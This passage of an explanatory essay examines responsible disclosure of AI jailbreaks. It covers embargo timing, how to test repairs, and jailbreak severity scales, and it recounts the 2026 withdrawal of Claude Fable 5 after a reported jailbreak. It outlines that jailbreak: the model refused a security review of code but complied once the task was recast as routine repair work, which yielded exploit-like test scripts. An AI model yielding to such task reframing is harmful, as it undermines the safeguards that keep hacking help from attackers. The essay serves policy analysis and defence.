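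New models can also fail where old ones had improved. CNAS reports that the institute's testers needed hours to develop a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges and days to extend it to long tasks. A repair to one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, and a finder who waited for the repair should test the new model before publishing.

### Deciding whether a repair has worked

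"Fixed" can mean several things. CNAS's list of responses includes patching a single jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people who have proved their identity, and withdrawing the model from the public. Broader corrections stop more attacks but also block more harmless requests. Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing they would frustrate some legitimate users. A developer that wants to avoid frustrating users has a reason to choose the narrowest repair and declare the flaw fixed.

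A tester can distinguish a narrow repair from a broad one by keeping some variants of the jailbreak secret. Suppose the publisher of detective novels says it has fixed the jailbreak that made its chatbot name murderers. The tester had prepared 50 variants, given the publisher ten to help with the repair, and kept the other 40. If none of the ten still work but 15 of the 40 do, the publisher has mostly blocked particular wordings.

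If the chatbot resists all 40, the success rate for similar variants is probably below about 7%. That may still be too high, because at 7%, someone who tried ten new variants would have about an even chance of at least one success. The acceptable rate depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. A publisher can tolerate more risk of leaking a novel's ending than an AI company can of leaking information about a weapon.

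Developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a complete repair is usually impossible. The 2023 researchers extracted training data from open models as well as ChatGPT, and existing copies of those open models still contain the memorised data. A promise to publish "after the fix" has no clear meaning for these models.

### Embargoes when AI finds the flaws

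In 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to question embargoes for another reason. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote to a security mailing list on 28 April about a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI models. Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw a model had found, in which case there would be little point in keeping it secret.

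The next day Stanley added some practical reasons. The projects already limited embargoes to 90 days, but they were handling so many private reports that they sometimes revealed flaws by accident. Developers were also using public AI services to help fix flaws, which gave embargoed information to outside companies. More people could help if the reports were public from the start.

Stanley's colleagues objected that new information took about six months to get into a public model, longer than the embargo. They also said that in some business contracts, the AI company promised not to let its model learn from customers' data. Finally, they argued that searching with AI takes time and money, so a flaw found that way is not necessarily easy to find.

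Dahlman (2026), replying in the same discussion, similarly distinguished a flaw that a small free model finds on a home computer from one that Anthropic spends tens of thousands of dollars to find. Dahlman also thought that AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws more than their repair, and that abandoning embargoes would interrupt already overloaded maintainers without producing repairs any sooner.

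Both sides have a point, because the right length for an embargo depends on both how quickly someone else might find the flaw and how quickly it can be repaired. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance each week that someone else finds a certain flaw. Over 90 days, the chance is about 48%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 20%, the chance over 90 days rises to 94%, so a long embargo looks less useful. Over 14 days the chance is only 36%, but if the repair isn't ready by then, publication makes the flaw available to everyone. A shorter embargo helps only if the repair can be faster too, or if users can protect themselves without it.

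Existing time limits vary widely. Dahlman gave 14 days as the maximum for flaws reported to the mailing lists. Google used 90 days for SHA-1, and Anthropic allows up to 135 days for the software flaws Mythos Preview found. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, sets no strict timeline. OpenAI usually waits for the maker's consent before publishing, but may go ahead without it if attackers are already exploiting the flaw or the maker does not respond or act diligently.

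None of these limits was designed for jailbreaks. The developer of a hosted model can add a filter without waiting for customers to install an update, so two weeks may be plenty. Retraining a model to resist a whole class of attacks could take much longer than 90 days. A single date for publishing everything would therefore either delay the warning too long or release the prompt too soon.

It would be better to announce the flaw and release the prompt separately. The finder could set a date for announcing which models are vulnerable and how badly, whether or not their developers have responded, but release the prompt only after an independent tester has confirmed the repair.

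### When to publish everything

Full publication is clearly beneficial when attackers can no longer do much with the method and other people can learn something from it that a summary would not teach. HAWK met both conditions on the first day because no one was using it and designers of similar schemes could study the mathematics for weaknesses in their own work. The 2008 attack nearly met them by June 2009, except for a Microsoft service that everyone had overlooked.

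For a jailbreak, the first condition means the repair has blocked, on every affected company's products, variants the developer had not seen.

The second condition is often harder to meet. Researchers can learn from a new attack method how a whole class of safeguards fails, which may justify a detailed paper. But the exact wording of a prompt built from known techniques, such as Barton-Cooper's, usually adds little to a general description.

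If the jailbreak reveals only something harmless, such as the ending of a novel, the finder can publish much sooner, because little damage would follow if the repair turned out not to work. If it enables serious harm and works on open-weight models, the finder may never be able to publish the prompt safely.

Retiring a hosted model is the nearest equivalent to HAWK's withdrawal. Once the developer has shut the model down, nobody can attack it. Someone who found a jailbreak for it can then publish the method in full at little risk, provided they have checked that it also fails on the models still in use, including open-weight ones.

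## The reported jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. The US government had restricted them after hearing of a jailbreak. Few people outside the government and the companies involved had seen the evidence.

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards against hacking that the company had ever used.

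### From release to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within about two days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

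According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials that night to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The two accounts are compatible because Jassy may have raised the matter before Amazon sent the report.

The accounts of Friday are harder to reconcile. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing anything.

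The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic said it arrived at 5:21 p.m., while news outlets gave times between just after 5:00 and 5:30. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script queried Fable every minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m.

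On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, but he kept the restrictions on Fable. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, which some outlets mistakenly give as the date the controls ended.

### What the public could see

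Neither Amazon nor the government published the report. Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, and his department declined to comment on it, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter was confidential, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence.

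The outline of the method, by contrast, was public within hours. Anthropic summarised it in one sentence of its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening. The company said the government had given it only "verbal evidence", but that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order.

Anthropic had also shown the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She thought she was the only outside expert who had read it. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They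 then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

Readers therefore knew roughly how the jailbreak worked, but not how many flaws Fable had found, how often the technique failed or why officials considered it dangerous. They also had no neutral reviewer, because Anthropic had chosen Moussouris, although she said the company was not paying her. The administration had shown Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and officials felt they had "proof" but did not publish it.

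Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. If so, it looks less as though Amazon bypassed Anthropic. It is also unclear what the other companies reported.

The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the order. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

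Because so little had been published, some reporters initially suspected the wrong jailbreak. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked the order to a 9 June announcement by Britain's AI Security Institute that it had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable.

### A dispute about severity

Anthropic accepted that the technique had got past Fable's safeguards but denied that this mattered much. In its first statement, it called the jailbreak narrow and said the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known.

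Anthropic gave more evidence on 30 June. It had found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model the company tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older Anthropic model.

That code is the most awkward part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic's published categories treat fixing simple flaws as benign but developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which Fable's filters are supposed to block. The scripts that Moussouris describes as testing repairs may be the same code, because one way to test a repair is to check whether an attack on the flaw still works. Defenders do this every day, but a criminal could use the same code on an unrepaired system.

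David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a bypass of the safeguards separating the public from Mythos's hacking abilities was serious almost by definition. Officials were worried about what a jailbroken Fable might do, while Anthropic was describing what it had done in Amazon's tests, so both could be right. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows only that the flaws in the report were easy to find. Such flaws can show that a safeguard failed, but not how far an attacker could go once past it.

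The decisive test would have been to try the technique on flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but did not say whether anyone had tried it on such flaws.

### Scales for grading a jailbreak

The two sides also had no agreed scale on which to place the finding. 0DIN already used one for the reports it buys. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, it calculates a score from 0 to 10 as

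10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3F + 0.3D)

where V is the share of tested developers whose models are vulnerable, M is the share of tested models, F is how well the jailbreak adapts to different subjects, and D is how dangerous the answers are.

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was working on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four dimensions and add up the scores to find its level. They may raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example because a fix is unlikely soon, but they may not lower it.

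CNAS had proposed four dimensions of its own on 26 June, without turning them into a number. The three approaches overlap only partly:

| What the grader considers | CJS | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | yes, compared with existing tools | yes, including whether it is available elsewhere | yes |
| Range of tasks or subjects | yes | yes | yes |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | yes | no | no |
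| Single answers or long tasks | no | yes | no |
| How easily others can get it | yes | yes | no |
| Number of developers and models affected | no | no | yes |

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many hacking tasks is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

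Another example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak with the same result would now be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Log4Shell drops to CJS-0 because any jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets that grade, however easy it is to use. Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic's main defence in June became the deciding question in a scale it drafted afterwards. The question is still sensible because a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new does little harm. Amazon's involvement also makes the scale look less self-serving.

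Under this rule, if one company releases a capable model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's comparable models are rated less severe, even though more people can now do harm. The scale may be useful for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a run of low ratings would not show that AI models were becoming safer.

0DIN's formula can rank the same jailbreaks quite differently from the CJS scale. Suppose a jailbreak works on only one of ten models, and so for only one of five developers. 0DIN's formula would give it at most 6.65 out of 10, even with full marks for flexibility and danger. On the CJS scale, it might be critical because no other model offers the same help. 0DIN's customers use many different models, so it makes sense for 0DIN to consider how widely a jailbreak works. A government worried about one unusually capable model would learn more from the CJS scale.

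Keeping a jailbreak secret also lowers its CJS rating, because a confidential jailbreak scores zero for how easily others can obtain it. That zero is correct only if nobody else has found the jailbreak, which graders can rarely know. A low score may also give the developer less reason to hurry, so a finder who behaves responsibly could wait longer for a repair. Graders would learn more by estimating how long an independent search would take, as FAR.AI did, than by asking who has the prompt today.

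### Precaution or overreaction

On 12 June, officials had some good reasons to act. The warning came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and the NSA had looked at it. Anthropic itself had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. A few days without Fable would be an inconvenience, but nobody could undo an attack on a bank or a power grid. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak or paused access.

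That remark also suggests that more than severity mattered. Officials objected to Anthropic's attitude as well as to the flaw, and the source complained of a "lack of seriousness".

One argument against the order is that Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable, when the reported jailbreak got past Fable's safeguards. The trusted partners who used Mythos already had a version with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's would have given them little. Restricting Mythos makes more sense if officials were also worried about who had access to it, as the reports about China suggest.

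Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable's abilities were not unique and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders. Their experience gives the general argument weight, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is not independent evidence about the jailbreak. Anthropic said that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

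The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether a company exports a model by letting someone send it questions, since the user never receives the model. Lutnick had also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China, to support restrictions on nearly all foreigners. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that an executive order issued earlier that month had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of advanced models.

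Pausing Fable alone for a few days would have been a reasonable precaution, given what officials knew. Restricting both models for longer without publishing any evidence is much harder to justify, especially after Anthropic made a specific claim, which the government could test, about other models.

The end of the controls did not settle the argument. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. The filter also interrupts routine programming more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, and she was right that there would be a drawback. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, so it is little evidence of how well the filter blocks variants.

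Lutnick said the controls were lifted because his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", roughly the danger of the models reaching the wrong people. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear what had changed officials' minds. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. These promises may have influenced the decision more than the filter did.

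### The CNAS recommendations

CNAS published its analysis while Fable was still offline. It did not take a side on how serious the jailbreak was. It argued that some jailbreaks are inevitable and that the government needs a predictable way to respond to them. It made four recommendations:

1. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, should meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.
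2. The two agencies should set up a permanent process that receives reports, reproduces each attack and its variants, tries them on other companies' models, and decides what the public can safely learn.
3. They should grade each jailbreak on the four dimensions CNAS proposed.
4. The government should match its response to the grade, with withdrawal of the model among the strongest options.

The permanent process would have helped most in June. Testing the technique on other companies' models would have confirmed or refuted Anthropic's main claim, probably within days, without making the method public. Officials would not have known what to do from a grade alone, because CNAS did not say how severe a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model offline.

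The choice of agencies is also open to question. If the NSA was pressing for export controls before Fable's release, it was not a neutral judge of whether the jailbreak justified them. CAISI may be better placed to grade jailbreaks, although it belongs to the department that issued the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If CAISI had published that finding itself in June, outsiders would have had better evidence than the two sides' own accounts.

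### The release of GPT-5.6 Sol

The government treated the next leading model differently. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of vetted partners. Officials approved a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day. By then, Britain's AI Security Institute had already found universal jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking.

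*Policy Pulse* relayed the argument that these jailbreaks were worse than Amazon's because they were universal and worked for long tasks. They were clearly worse on two of the CNAS dimensions, range and length of task. Forkast called the different treatment a "policy asymmetry".

The decisions could still be consistent. The institute found its jailbreaks before the public release, and OpenAI reproduced them and strengthened its safeguards. Fable was already in use when Amazon reported its finding. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have been less dangerous once jailbroken. In OpenAI's tests it could not complete an attack on a well-defended target by itself, and an official had told Axios in June that only models at Mythos's level or above were a national security concern. A universal jailbreak of a weaker model could then matter less than a narrow jailbreak of a stronger one.

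But the same facts also fit a less flattering explanation, that the administration may simply have trusted OpenAI more. It had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since at least February over military use of its models. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls. The two cases differ in timing, capability and politics, so comparing them is not enough to tell which difference mattered. A published grade for each jailbreak would have made that easier.

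### Comparison with the 2010 challenge

Xie and Feng published their MD5 collision but withheld the method for finding it, whereas in June 2026 the outline of the jailbreak method became public and the evidence for it remained secret.

| | Single-block collision, 2010 | Fable 5 jailbreak, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public proof | two messages that anyone could hash | none |
| Method | withheld | full report withheld, outline public the same day |
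| Who received the details | nobody, as far as is known | Anthropic, US officials and one outside expert |
| What attackers already had | faster attacks and free software | other models with similar abilities, by Anthropic's account |
| Who could make a repair | nobody, so users had to abandon MD5 | Anthropic |
| Prize | $10,000 | none |
| What followed | a different attack 13 months later | export controls within about a day |

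In both cases, the finders kept the details from people who might misuse them, and attackers probably lost little as a result. The consequences differed because the claims went to different recipients. Xie and Feng announced theirs to cryptographers, who could check it but had no authority to act on it. Amazon took its finding to officials who could restrict a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Keeping a report confidential doesn't limit what its recipient can do with it.

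A prize would have been a poor way to resolve the dispute. Stevens's attack of January 2012 was useful because it added to cryptographers' knowledge of single-block collisions. In June 2026, both sides already accepted that Fable's safeguards could fail, and a second jailbreak would not have shown how serious the first one was. A commitment would not have helped either, because proving that a report existed on 11 June would not show how dangerous the jailbreak it described was.

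Amazon could still have offered a limited public proof, however. Its researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves, in code written for the test. Amazon could have published one of these files, along with Fable's repair, without exposing a flaw in real software. Outsiders could then have given the same file to other models and checked Anthropic's claim, even while Fable was offline. They would still not have known whether the technique worked on harder flaws, which they could have tested only with access to Fable.
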